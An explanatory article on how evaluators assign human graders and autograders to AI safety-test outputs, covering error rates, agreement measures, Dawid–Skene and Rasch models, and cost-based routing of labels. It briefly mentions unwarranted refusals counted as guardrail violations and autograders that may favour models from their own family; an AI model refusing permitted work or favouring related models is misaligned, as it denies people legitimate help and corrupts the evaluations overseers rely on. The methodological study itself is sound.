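# Allocating human graders to AI model outputs in safety evaluations

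## What human graders do in a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model produces harmful, false or dangerous material, or could help someone do serious damage. The evaluator gives the model a set of prompts or tasks and judges each output, which may be one reply, one conversation, or the full record of an agent's actions. A grader is a person who judges outputs, and a label is one grader's recorded judgement of one output. Evaluators now leave much of this work to autograders, which are models that judge other models' outputs. People still grade where the question calls for expertise, and they check the autograders.

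The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes automated tests that produce thousands of transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long, and a case study of 6,390 transcripts. At half an hour each, one grader would need eighty working weeks to read that set once. An evaluator therefore has to choose which outputs people read, who reads each one, and how many people read it.

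### From prompt to published figure

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a government pilot in which five organisations submitted seven AI applications to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In one scenario, meal planning, an application receives a scripted prompt for a Fourth of July barbecue menu that takes account of a nut allergy, and replies. A grader then reads the dialogue and answers fixed questions, including whether the application violated a guardrail. Violations include both releasing prohibited content and withholding permitted content, such as through an unwarranted refusal.

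Four graders produced 964 sets of risk answers for the pilot's 508 dialogues. On the guardrail question, NIST (2025) counts 185 answers of "yes", 445 of "no" and 111 of "unable to determine"; in the other 223 cases, an earlier answer had made the question moot. After a step that NIST calls calibration, the counts are 49 "yes" and 218 "no". Among the "yes" and "no" answers, the share reporting a violation fell from 29 to 18 per cent. The second count covers far fewer answers, so the drop may be due as much to which answers remained as to any change in them.

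NIST turns the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10. Its published scores are consistent with averaging the questions, averaging the graders' score with the testers' own questionnaire where there is one, and taking the highest score from three kinds of test as the headline. For one meal planner, the graders' five question scores on scripted dialogues average 6.30. Deliberate attacks on the application scored 3.39 and trials with ordinary users 2.80, so the headline is 6.30. Labels that cost the same to collect can therefore affect the headline very unequally. If the graders had been one point harsher throughout on the scripted dialogues, the headline would have risen by a point, but the same harshness on the attack dialogues would not have changed it.

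*BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, gave graders tighter instructions than NIST did. Graders received the output, its risk category and the relevant safety rule, and decided only whether the output broke that rule. Individual graders still matched the benchmark's model-written labels on just 72.6 per cent of responses. *BabelSafe* had deliberately placed the responses near the boundary of the policy.

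When several people label one output, the evaluator has to combine their labels, which is called aggregation. The two graders in *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) chose among allowing, warning, sending for review and refusing. They agreed on 23,787 of 27,819 labels. The 4,032 disagreements went to adjudication, as did 932 cases in which the graders agreed but a separate model assessment differed.

Majority vote is the common alternative, and it can hide a lot of disagreement. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, collected 40 labels per safety question on 990 chatbot conversations. For about a quarter of the conversations, "safe" and "unsafe" each received between 15 and 25 votes. If opinion on an output is evenly divided, three graders picked at random will all agree one time in four, and their labels will show no disagreement.

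*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) argues against majority vote as the default standard for scoring a classifier, such as an autograder. It recommends scoring the classifier against each grader separately and averaging the scores if no objectively correct label exists, or if missing a flagrant violation is worse than missing a borderline one. It also proves that when a correct label exists and all mistakes are equally bad, no finite panel of graders is guaranteed to produce the score that the true labels would give.

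### Who grades, and for what purpose

Some of the most important labels come from very small panels. Anthropic had specialists in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity develop catastrophic scenarios with Claude Mythos 5.1 and then rate them for its September 2026 system card, the safety document that accompanies a model's release. They scored feasibility from 0 to 3 and "uplift", or how much useful help the model gave, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, a third gave it 0, and the biologists' median was 2. Anthropic relied partly on these ratings when it decided that the model could not replace the scarce expertise needed for novel weapons.

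With so few chemists and such a wide spread, the choice of one grader could change the result. The experts were also rating scenarios they had helped write, which Anthropic calls self-grading in its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5. In a separate exercise in the September card, the same independent graders scored every team's plan for protecting crops against an engineered pathogen. This makes the comparison between teams fairer because a harsh grader marks every team harshly.

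Published benchmarks tend to use people to check the labelling scheme or the autograder. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which tests agents that operate phones, had two product-operations professionals independently label 200 outputs from eight models, and a third expert adjudicated. The labels were safe, unsafe, and a third category for outputs that were incomplete, malformed or aimed at the wrong target. The graders saw neither the model's name nor any automated score. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) compared an autograder with four computer science undergraduates, who rated responses to 120 prompts. On severity of harm, the autograder differed from the students' average about as much as one student differed from the average of the other three. This is a reasonable test of whether the autograder can replace a student, but it does not test whether students are good judges of severity.

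### How graders err

If a policy settles which outputs are unsafe, a grader can err by missing an unsafe output or flagging a safe one. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe outputs the grader flags, and specificity is the share of safe outputs the grader passes.

Take 1,000 outputs, 40 of them unsafe, and a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. She flags 36 of the unsafe outputs and, by mistake, 48 of the 960 safe ones. Her 84 flags put the failure rate at 8.4 per cent when the truth is 4 per cent, and more than half of them are wrong. In general, if π is the true failure rate, s the sensitivity and t the specificity, the expected share of flagged outputs is

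πs + (1 − π)(1 − t).

When failures are rare, the second term can be much larger than the first. Lowering this grader's specificity by one percentage point adds almost ten false flags, while lowering her sensitivity by the same amount removes less than half a true flag.

Label noise is the difference between the recorded labels and the labels the evaluator meant to collect. Resnick and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a mismatch between what a grader reports and what the grader thinks, and they trace it to inattention, fatigue, lack of expertise and unclear instructions. In the chatbot study, Aroyo and colleagues repeated their exercise after four months with 19 of the same graders. Eleven of them contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Some of those reversals may be changes of mind rather than errors, but an evaluator who collects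 one label per output cannot tell which.

### Three aims

How much these errors matter depends on what the evaluator wants to learn.

**Deciding about each output.** Fixing a benchmark's reference answers or screening transcripts for incidents requires a correct verdict on every output. In the example above, a second reading of the 84 flagged outputs would remove most of the false flags with less than a tenth of the work of rereading everything. The four missed outputs are harder to find because they are among the 916 that the grader passed. Extra labels should go to outputs where another opinion could plausibly change the verdict, and obvious cases need few.

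Graders can estimate a failure rate by labeling a random sample of outputs. Some of their labels can be wrong, provided that the evaluator knows their error rates well enough to allow for them. When failures are rare, graders must read many outputs to find a few. In the corpus behind *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 1,535 of 41,944 prompt-and-response pairs are harmful, so a random sample of 500 would contain about 18 harmful pairs. Graders who read only suspicious-looking outputs would find more failures per hour, but the share they flagged would no longer estimate the overall failure rate.

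When an evaluator ranks models, only the order matters, and errors that fall equally on every model don't change it. Suppose model A fails 4 per cent of the time and model B 6 per cent. The grader in the example would report 8.4 and 10.1 per cent, which are both too high but in the right order. If a colleague with the same sensitivity but a specificity of 0.98 graded model B instead, its reported rate would be 7.3 per cent, and it would wrongly appear safer than model A. An evaluator should therefore have each grader read outputs from all the models, on the same prompts and without knowing which model produced which output.

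Developers often publish figures that serve only the last of these aims. For one set of scores in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI used prompts from cases that its existing models were handling badly. It warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic and includes earlier models' scores to indicate relative performance.

Grading errors distort percentage improvements more easily than rankings. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI estimated that an updated model broke its mental health guidelines 65 to 80 per cent less often, based on automated tests, real traffic and the judgements of independent clinicians. *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, gave the numbers as more than 170 clinicians and over 1,800 responses. False flags common to both models make such an improvement look smaller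 than it is. Going from model B to model A above cuts failures by a third, but the grader's figures would suggest a cut of 17 per cent.

### Agreement between graders

Evaluators seldom know their graders' sensitivity and specificity, so they commonly report how far the graders agree. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, and it misleads when unsafe outputs are rare. Two graders label the same 1,000 outputs:

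| | B: unsafe | B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: unsafe** | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| **A: safe** | 20 | 950 | 970 |
| **Total** | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The two graders agree on 960 of the 1,000 outputs, or 96 per cent. But each flagged 30 outputs, and only ten of those were flagged by both. A grader who passed every output without reading it would agree with grader A 97 per cent of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

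κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement to expect if each grader handed out the same number of flags at random. Here pₑ = 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.9418, so κ = (0.96 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418) = 0.31. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, which is exactly what the grader who read nothing would get.

Kappa depends on the outputs as well as on the graders. Two graders with the sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.95 used above, making their mistakes independently, would reach a kappa of 0.72 on a set of outputs that was half unsafe and 0.36 on a set that was 4 per cent unsafe. Krippendorff's alpha, which extends the idea to any number of graders and to missing labels, has the same property. *OpenSafeIntent* uses Gwet's AC1 instead, because most labels were expected to fall in one class. AC1 estimates chance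 agreement differently, and for the table above it comes to 0.96. An evaluator could therefore report agreement on the same labels as 0.31 or 0.96, so the table itself is more useful to readers.

A real case shows how much the table can add. Two people checked a sample for *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* and agreed on 92.57 per cent of it, with a kappa of 0.664. One marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other 103. Working backwards from these figures suggests a sample of 1,050 pairs, with 93 marked as harmful by both people and another 78 by only one. They therefore disagreed on nearly half of the pairs that either of them flagged.

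Agreement does not establish that the labels are right, since graders can share a mistake. Resnick and colleagues give an example in which the human labels are 90 per cent accurate and a classifier matches 90 per cent of them. The classifier might be perfect, or it might be only 80 per cent accurate if it repeats all of the humans' errors and adds some of its own. In specialist fields, there may be no settled answer. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) raises the possibility that mental health experts differ because they hold different views of what a good response is.

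### The allocation problem

The evaluator has a set of outputs, a pool of graders who differ in skill and price, a budget, and a penalty for each kind of mistake. She must decide which graders label which outputs so that the total penalty for the remaining mistakes is as small as possible.

In symbols, number the outputs i = 1, …, N and let yᵢ be 1 if output i is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Number the graders j = 1, …, J. Grader j charges cⱼ per label and has sensitivity sⱼ and specificity tⱼ; an autograder can enter the pool as one more grader with a very low price. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if grader j labels output i and 0 otherwise. The budget B requires that

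Σᵢ Σⱼ cⱼxᵢⱼ ≤ B.

Aggregation turns the labels on output i into a verdict ŷᵢ, again 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. If passing an unsafe output costs M and flagging a safe one costs F, an evaluator who must decide about each output chooses the xᵢⱼ, and the method of aggregation, to minimise the expected value of

Σᵢ [M yᵢ(1 − ŷᵢ) + F(1 − yᵢ)ŷᵢ].

The goal when estimating a failure rate is to minimise the expected squared error of the estimate. When ranking models, the goal is to minimise the chance of putting them in the wrong order, weighted by how bad the wrong choice would be.

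These goals can require spending the same budget differently. Suppose the evaluator has a budget of 1,200 for the 1,000 outputs described earlier. A generalist charges 1 per label and has the error rates used above, while a specialist charges 10 and makes no errors. To screen for incidents, the evaluator might have the generalist read every output and spend the remaining 200 on having the specialist read 20 of the 84 flagged outputs. To estimate the failure rate, she might do better to spend the whole budget on specialist labels for a random sample of 120 outputs. That estimate would have a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, while the generalist's uncorrected count would overstate the failure rate by 4.4 percentage points.

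In practice, a long transcript costs more to grade than a short reply, and a chemist's accuracy does not carry over to virology, so price and error rate depend on both the grader and the output. The evaluator can also see the first label before deciding whether to order a second. She usually doesn't know sⱼ or tⱼ for any grader at the start.

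## Estimating how often each grader is wrong

An evaluator usually has only the labels that graders recorded, not the true labels, so she cannot count each grader's mistakes directly. When several graders label the same output, their agreements and disagreements provide some information about who tends to be wrong.

### Majority vote

The simplest policy treats all graders as equally reliable and takes the majority's verdict. Suppose five graders each err 20 per cent of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong when three, four or five of them err on the same output, which has probability

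10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ = 0.058.

Five mediocre graders together reach the wrong verdict 5.8 per cent of the time, and three do so 10.4 per cent of the time.

The method does worse when graders differ in skill. If one grader errs 5 per cent of the time and two others err 30 per cent of the time, their majority is wrong on 11 per cent of outputs. The evaluator would do better to ignore the two weaker graders, or to weight each label according to its grader's error rate.

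### Weighting labels by Bayes' rule

Those weights come from Bayes' rule. The calculation starts with the odds that an output is unsafe before anyone has read it. Each flag from a grader with sensitivity s and specificity t multiplies the odds by s/(1 − t), and each pass multiplies them by (1 − s)/t.

Suppose 10 per cent of outputs are unsafe, so the starting odds are 1 to 9. If every grader has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, a flag multiplies the odds by 8 and a pass multiplies them by 0.22. One flag raises the probability that the output is unsafe to 47 per cent, and two raise it to about 88 per cent. One flag and one pass give about 16 per cent, which is still above the starting 10 per cent because a flag from these graders is stronger evidence than a pass.

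When graders differ in accuracy, the weighted result can overturn the majority. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through an example that translates easily into safety terms. A fifth of outputs are unsafe. Two graders flag an output, one with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.60, the other with 0.65 and 0.70. A third grader, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, passes it. The probability that the output is unsafe is only 11 per cent. It would be only 34 per cent if half of all outputs were unsafe, so the low starting rate explains only part of the result.

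The same arithmetic shows that a biased grader can still contribute a lot. Someone who flags 99 per cent of unsafe outputs and half of the safe ones scores poorly on accuracy, and her flags are weak evidence, but each pass divides the odds that an output is unsafe by 50. A single voting weight per grader cannot capture this, because her flags and passes deserve very different weights. A grader who flags 90 per cent of both safe and unsafe outputs has no effect on the result, because each of her answers multiplies the odds by 1.

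### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Applying Bayes' rule requires the graders' error rates, which would be easy to compute if the evaluator knew the true labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated the error rates and the true labels together. They studied patient records, where doctors' accounts of the same patient can conflict and the true answer may be unavailable. For a safe-or-unsafe label, the procedure is as follows.

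1. Give each output i a provisional probability qᵢ of being unsafe. Majority vote will do: 1 if most graders flagged it, 0 if not.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and compute the failure rate and each grader's error rates from them. The failure rate is the average of the qᵢ. Grader j's sensitivity is the sum of qᵢ over the outputs she flagged, divided by the sum of qᵢ over all the outputs she labelled. Her specificity is the sum of (1 − qᵢ) over the outputs she passed, divided by the sum of (1 − qᵢ) over all the outputs she labelled.
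3. Put the new rates into Bayes' rule and recompute every qᵢ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Statisticians call this expectation–maximisation, or EM. If there are more than two possible labels, each grader gets a confusion matrix, a table showing how likely she is to give each label for each true answer.

Suppose three graders all label the same 5,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are unsafe, and their labels fall in exactly the proportions their true error rates imply. The evaluator sees only the labels and starts from the majority vote on each output.

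| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A: sensitivity, specificity | 0.88, 0.95 | 0.87, 0.94 | 0.90, 0.95 |
| Grader B: sensitivity, specificity | 0.86, 0.92 | 0.83, 0.91 | 0.80, 0.90 |
| Grader C: sensitivity, specificity | 0.70, 0.83 | 0.63, 0.81 | 0.60, 0.80 |
| Probability unsafe if B and C flag, A passes | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.39 |

The final estimates equal the true rates; with real labels, they would be somewhat off by chance. Majority vote at first makes C look more accurate than C is, because the evaluator judges C against a majority that includes C's own vote. As the estimates improve, the 124 outputs that B and C flagged and A passed change from "unsafe" to "safe". Of these, 76 are safe, so total mistakes fall only from 256 to 228. The evaluator gains more from learning that C misses 40 per cent of unsafe outputs, which she can use when she assigns the next batch.

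Two graders are not enough to estimate how often each is wrong. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data*, a 1984 paper subtitled *the case for using three observers*, points out that sensitivities and specificities can be estimated from three independent observers but not from a comparison of two fallible ones. Two graders' labels fill a four-cell table, which gives three independent proportions, but there are five unknowns: the failure rate and two error rates for each grader. Three graders give seven proportions for seven unknowns.

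Because of this shortage, the same results can fit very different failure rates. In the earlier agreement table, two graders each flagged 30 of 1,000 outputs, and ten outputs were flagged by both. The table fits perfectly with a failure rate of 9 per cent if 90 outputs are unsafe, each grader catches a third of them, and neither flags a safe one. It fits equally well with a failure rate of about 1 per cent if fewer than ten outputs are unsafe, both graders catch them all, and each wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest.

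Even with three graders, swapping "safe" and "unsafe" and changing everyone's error rates to match fits the labels equally well. *BayesPath* (2026), which adapts the algorithm to a system for reading pathology slides, resolves this ambiguity with prior beliefs about each slide. Starting from majority vote resolves it by assuming that most graders do better than chance. EM can also converge on a suboptimal solution, and *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that the quality of its solutions is hard to characterise in general. Evaluators can guard against a poor solution by running EM from several starting points.

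Having some true labels also helps. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the algorithm with only two annotators, both language models, and set the starting values from 400 human labels. It also used a prior that favoured accurate annotators. With only two annotators, the estimates must depend heavily on the human labels and the prior.

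Passonneau and Carpenter tried the algorithm on a large scale, asking 228 crowd workers to choose the dictionary sense of a word in a given sentence. They covered 45 words and collected up to 25 labels per sentence. For 42 of the words, the model assigned a probability above 0.99 to at least 80 per cent of its chosen senses, even though trained students had agreed poorly on many of the same words. There was no independent answer key, so those probabilities measure the model's confidence more than its accuracy. The model combines labels as if they were independent, which easily produces near-certainty when there are 20 or more of them.

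The basic algorithm also uses the same error rates for a grader on blatant and borderline outputs. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a variant called GLAD, which sets the chance of a correct label at 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the grader's ability and β is how easy the output is to label. A grader with an ability of 2 is right 88 per cent of the time when β is 1, and 62 per cent of the time when β is 0.25. GLAD adds an unknown for every output, so the evaluator needs more labels per output to estimate it.

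### Severity and the many-facet Rasch model

Dawid–Skene suits questions with one right answer. Many evaluations ask for a score, and graders can each be consistent but set different thresholds for each score. Essay examiners have the same problem, and the psychometrician John Michael Linacre developed the many-facet Rasch model for such cases in 1989. It belongs to item response theory, a family of models that test designers use to separate a candidate's ability from a question's difficulty.

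For output i, question q and grader j, the model is

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θᵢ − δ_q − αⱼ − τₖ,

where Pₖ is the probability that the grader gives score k. The output's level on whatever the scale measures is θᵢ. The difficulty of getting a high score on the question is δ_q, the grader's severity is αⱼ, and the extra hurdle between score k − 1 and score k is τₖ. If the scale measures harmfulness, a "severe" grader is one who is reluctant to give high harm scores, so she flags less.

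If a yes-or-no question has δ and τ at zero and an output has a level of 1, a grader with a severity of −1 flags the output with probability 0.88, and one with a severity of +1 flags it with probability 0.50. Under the model, these graders may well disagree without either having made a mistake. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, therefore look for consistency within each grader and do not require graders to match. They fitted the model to ten questions about each of 50,070 social media comments, answered by 11,143 people. The estimated severities had a reliability of 94 per cent, so little of the spread between graders was estimation error.

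Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, placed nine language models on the scale that the human raters had set. All nine flagged more readily than the median person, but the gap varied by question. The models were especially ready to call a comment hate speech, and generally slower than their overall severity implied to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Correcting each autograder with a single severity figure would therefore give wrong results on those questions. On the violence question, the models' agreement was respectable (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758), but they used the five answer categories in a disordered way.

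Correcting for graders' severity can change which model looks best. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalysed 6,312 ratings that 15 graders gave to news summaries from 19 sources, most of them OpenAI's experimental models. The model with the highest raw average was trained on reference summaries. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked first, ahead of the summaries written by people. A notably harsh grader had scored one of those two. However, the researchers fitted the statistical model separately for each source because they could not get estimates from a joint version. Separate fits do not automatically share a scale, so the evidence for the new ranking is weaker than the evidence that the graders differed.

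### Comparing people with autograders

An evaluator who uses autograders wants to know whether they grade differently from people, and also which of the models under test is better. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute answer both with one regression. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, build it up from a simple case: a researcher and an autograder both score two models' answers to the same 50 questions. For a flag-or-pass label, the equivalent model is

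log-odds of a flag = β₀ + β₁G + β₂M,

where G is +1 for the autograder and −1 for the person, and M is +1 for model A and −1 for model B. The gap between the two graders is 2β₁. If β₁ is 0.4 and the person flags 10 per cent of a certain kind of output, the autograder flags about 20 per cent. Meanwhile, β₂ compares the two models after allowing for the difference between graders. For scores from 1 to 10, the same sum gives a position on a hidden continuous scale, and the regression estimates the cut-points that divide the scale into scores.

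The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of values for each coefficient, with probabilities attached, which is useful when there are few labels. The evaluator can add a term for each pairing of grader and model to test whether an autograder favours models from its own family, and a term for length to test whether it favours long answers. When there are several people and several autograders, Dubois and colleagues give each grader an individual effect drawn from a distribution for its type. This pulls the estimate for a grader with few labels towards the average for people or for autograders.

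The regression can also explain poor agreement. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, which would normally suggest that the labels were useless. Dubois and colleagues subtracted each grader's average tendency, simulated the scores again, and found much higher agreement, because the graders had judged the answers similarly but used different parts of the scale. An evaluator can correct a constant offset like this, but erratic grading requires more labels or different graders.

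All the examples use simulated data, so they show that the method can recover patterns its designers put into the data, but not how often real graders follow such clear patterns. The regression compares an autograder with people, as an agreement statistic does, and cannot show which of them is right.

### Graders must overlap

All of these methods constrain how graders are allocated to outputs. Suppose Ana and Ben grade outputs 1 to 500 and flag 5 per cent, while Carla and Dev grade outputs 501 to 1,000 and flag 10 per cent. The second batch may be worse, or Carla and Dev may be quicker to flag. In the Rasch model, the labels depend only on θᵢ − αⱼ, apart from the question and scale terms, so adding the same constant to every θ and every α in one batch does not change the predictions. More grading within the two batches therefore cannot distinguish between these explanations.

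The evaluator can solve this by having graders from the two teams read some of the same outputs. To check a plan, she can draw a line from each grader to each output that grader will read. The plan connects the graders if she can follow the lines from any grader to any other. Linacre (2013), in *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, advises starting the analysis as soon as the first ratings arrive, because graders who are supposed to change partners sometimes don't. If the teams are still unconnected when grading ends, the evaluator has to assume either that their batches were equally bad on average or that the teams were equally severe. The first assumption is reasonable if she assigned many outputs at random, but not if she divided them by topic.

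Judges can be connected with few ratings. In *Judging Plans and Facets*, Linacre (1997) starts with a plan in which 12 judges each score three essays by each of 32 candidates, for a total of 1,152 ratings. He then shows a plan with 96 ratings, in which only one judge reads each essay. The judges are still connected because different judges read the same candidate's essays, and each candidate is assumed to have one level of ability throughout. An evaluator could use this approach only by assuming that an AI model has one level of safety across its outputs, which is doubtful if it refuses chemical weapons requests but handles self-harm badly.

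Minimal plans also give imprecise estimates. If each grader shares outputs only with the next in a chain, errors accumulate along the chain. With a standard error of 0.3 at each link, the comparison between graders nine links apart has a standard error of 0.9. If everyone grades a common set, any two graders can be compared directly. Kennedy and colleagues combined the two approaches by having each person label 20 ordinary comments, which other people also labelled, and six from a shared reference set that ranged from supportive to genocidal.

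When failures are rare, a small random shared set contains too few unsafe outputs to estimate a grader's sensitivity precisely. With a failure rate of 4 per cent, a random set of 100 outputs contains about four unsafe ones. Even if the evaluator knew the true labels, her estimate for a grader with a sensitivity of 0.8 would have a standard error of 0.2. Reducing that to 0.06 takes roughly 50 unsafe outputs, or 1,250 random ones. The evaluator can instead add suspected failures to the shared set, provided that they are about as hard to spot as the failures she expects elsewhere.

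### What the models assume

The most important assumption is that graders err independently given the true label. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states this assumption for the Dawid–Skene model, and majority vote and the Bayesian weights above also depend on it. If a second grader copies the first, two flags give no more evidence than one, and the 88 per cent calculated earlier should be 47 per cent.

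Dawid–Skene can be further off because it estimates the graders' error rates from the same labels. Suppose two graders with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 always give identical labels, and a third, independent grader has 0.95 for both. If 10 per cent of outputs are unsafe, the best-fitting solution rates the two identical graders as perfect and puts the third grader's sensitivity at 0.47. An evaluator relying on that estimate would dismiss her best grader. Real graders seldom match so completely, but they do share some mistakes.

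The standard models also assume that a grader's habits stay the same. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises the ordinary Rasch model for assuming that all graders are equally consistent and that their severity doesn't depend on what they rate or in what order. More complex versions relax these assumptions, but they require estimating more parameters from the same labels.

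Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, examined the deviations in ratings that remain after a Rasch model accounts for graders' severity. They fitted separate Rasch models to ratings of 1,600 summaries by eight people and by 17 small language models. Among the three expert graders and the seven larger language models, the two groups' estimates of summary quality had a rank correlation of 0.69. The size of the remaining deviations, which shows where each group's ratings were erratic, had a correlation of just 0.09. The language models were most erratic when judging whether a summary was faithful to its source, and the people when judging whether it was coherent. An evaluator should therefore estimate error rates separately for people and autograders, and for each kind of question, wherever she has enough labels.

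## Choosing the next grader by expected utility

An evaluator who has estimated each grader's sensitivity and specificity can estimate a label's likely worth before she pays for it. She may be able to accept an output's current verdict, pay a crowd worker a little for an opinion, or pay an expert nine times as much. A routing rule determines which grader or autograder judges each output. One such rule uses expected utility, the sum of the values of a choice's possible results, each weighted by its probability.

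### The value of a label

Let p be the probability that an output is unsafe, given everything the evaluator knows so far. M is again the cost of passing an unsafe output (a miss), and F the cost of flagging a safe one (a false alarm). If she had to decide now, "safe" would have an expected cost of pM and "unsafe" an expected cost of (1 − p)F. She would choose the cheaper verdict, so her expected cost is

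C(p) = min[pM, (1 − p)F].

The two verdicts cost the same when p = F/(F + M). Above that threshold she should record the output as unsafe.

Now suppose that grader j, with sensitivity sⱼ and specificity tⱼ, labels the output. The evaluator sees a flag or a pass and again chooses the cheaper verdict. Before she knows which it will be, her expected cost is

Aⱼ(p) = min[psⱼM, (1 − p)(1 − tⱼ)F] + min[p(1 − sⱼ)M, (1 − p)tⱼF],

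where the first term covers a flag and the second a pass. The value of the label is C(p) − Aⱼ(p), and subtracting the price cⱼ gives the net gain. The evaluator computes the net gain for every available pair of output and grader, buys the label with the largest one, updates p by Bayes' rule, and starts again. She stops when no label has a positive net gain.

A label's value cannot be negative, because the evaluator can ignore the label. The value is zero if she would reach the same verdict whether the grader flags or passes the output, however accurate the grader is.

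The rule requires M and F to be in the same units as the prices, so someone has to decide how much it is worth spending on grading to avoid one missed failure. Any grading budget implies such a figure, though many evaluators would rather not state one.

### A worked example

An output is unsafe with probability 0.10, and a false alarm incurs a loss of 1. A crowd grader charges 0.05 and has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. An expert charges 0.45 and has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95.

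Suppose first that a miss carries a loss of 20. The expected loss is 0.10 × 20 = 2 if the evaluator records the output as safe and 0.90 × 1 = 0.90 if she records it as unsafe, so without another label she records it as unsafe. If the crowd grader flags the output, she keeps that verdict, which contributes 0.90 × 0.10 × 1 = 0.09 to the expected loss. If the crowd grader passes it, the probability that it is unsafe falls to 2.4 per cent and she switches to "safe", which contributes 0.10 × 0.20 × 20 = 0.40. The total is 0.49, so the label is worth 0.90 − 0.49 = 0.41.

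| | Miss costs 20 | Miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost with no new label | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Expected cost after a crowd label | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Value of the crowd label | 0.41 | 0 |
| Net gain from the crowd label | 0.36 | −0.05 |
| Expected cost after an expert label | 0.145 | 0.295 |
| Value of the expert label | 0.755 | 0.605 |
| Net gain from the expert label | 0.305 | 0.155 |

The expert's label is worth more in both columns, but when a miss costs 20, the gain is less than the extra 0.40 it costs. When a miss costs 50, the threshold for recording an output as unsafe drops from 4.8 to 2.0 per cent. A pass from the crowd grader leaves the probability that the output is unsafe at 2.4 per cent, which is above the new threshold, so the evaluator would record it as unsafe whatever the crowd grader decided, and only the expert's label could change her decision.

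With the other figures fixed, the crowd grader is the better purchase when a miss costs between 1.75 and about 24, and the expert is better from there up to 81. Above 81, no single label is worth its price, so an evaluator who follows this rule records the output as unsafe without anyone reading it. If she finds that absurd, she may have set F, the cost of a false alarm, too low. F should include any release delays and investigator time that false alarms cause.

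The probability p matters as much as the costs. When a miss costs 20, the crowd label is worth its price only on outputs whose probability of being unsafe is between about 0.9 and 17 per cent. Its value is highest at 4.8 per cent, where the two verdicts have the same expected cost. A single crowd label is worth nothing on an output with an even chance of being unsafe, because the evaluator would record the output as unsafe even after a pass.

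After buying the first label, the evaluator repeats the calculation. Suppose the loss from a miss is 20. If the crowd grader has flagged the output, neither grader's label is worth more than its price, and she records the output as unsafe. If the crowd grader has passed it, a second crowd label is worth 0.29 and she should buy it, while the expert's label is worth 0.41, slightly less than its price. She therefore gets a second label only for outputs that passed, because a miss is so much worse than a false alarm.

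With a fixed budget, money spent on one output is not available for another. The evaluator can account for this by multiplying every price by the same factor and raising the factor until her total spending fits the budget. If a miss costs 50, for example, she would stop buying the expert's label once the factor passed 1.34.

### Looking more than one label ahead

When a miss costs 50, one crowd label is worth nothing on its own, but adding a second is worthwhile because two passes reduce the probability that the output is unsafe to about 0.5 per cent, well below the threshold. Suppose the evaluator buys one crowd label, accepts a flag as final, and buys a second label only after a pass. The expected cost of mistakes falls from 0.90 to 0.37 and she spends 0.09 on labels on average, for a net gain of 0.44, nearly three times the gain from the expert's label. If she could also buy a third label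 after two passes, the gain would rise to 0.49. These figures assume that the crowd graders err independently.

An evaluator who looks only one label ahead never finds this plan. If she had no expert available, she would stop before buying anything.

The remedy is to include the option of buying further labels in the calculation. Let L(p) be the lowest expected total cost, counting both mistakes and labels, from probability p onwards. It satisfies

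L(p) = min{C(p), minⱼ [cⱼ + Pr(flag) L(p after a flag) + Pr(pass) L(p after a pass)]}.

The first option is to stop and decide. Each of the others is to pay a grader j for a label and then make the best choices given that label. The evaluator solves the equation by working backwards. She finds the best choice when only one more label is possible, uses that to find the best choice when two are possible, and so on.

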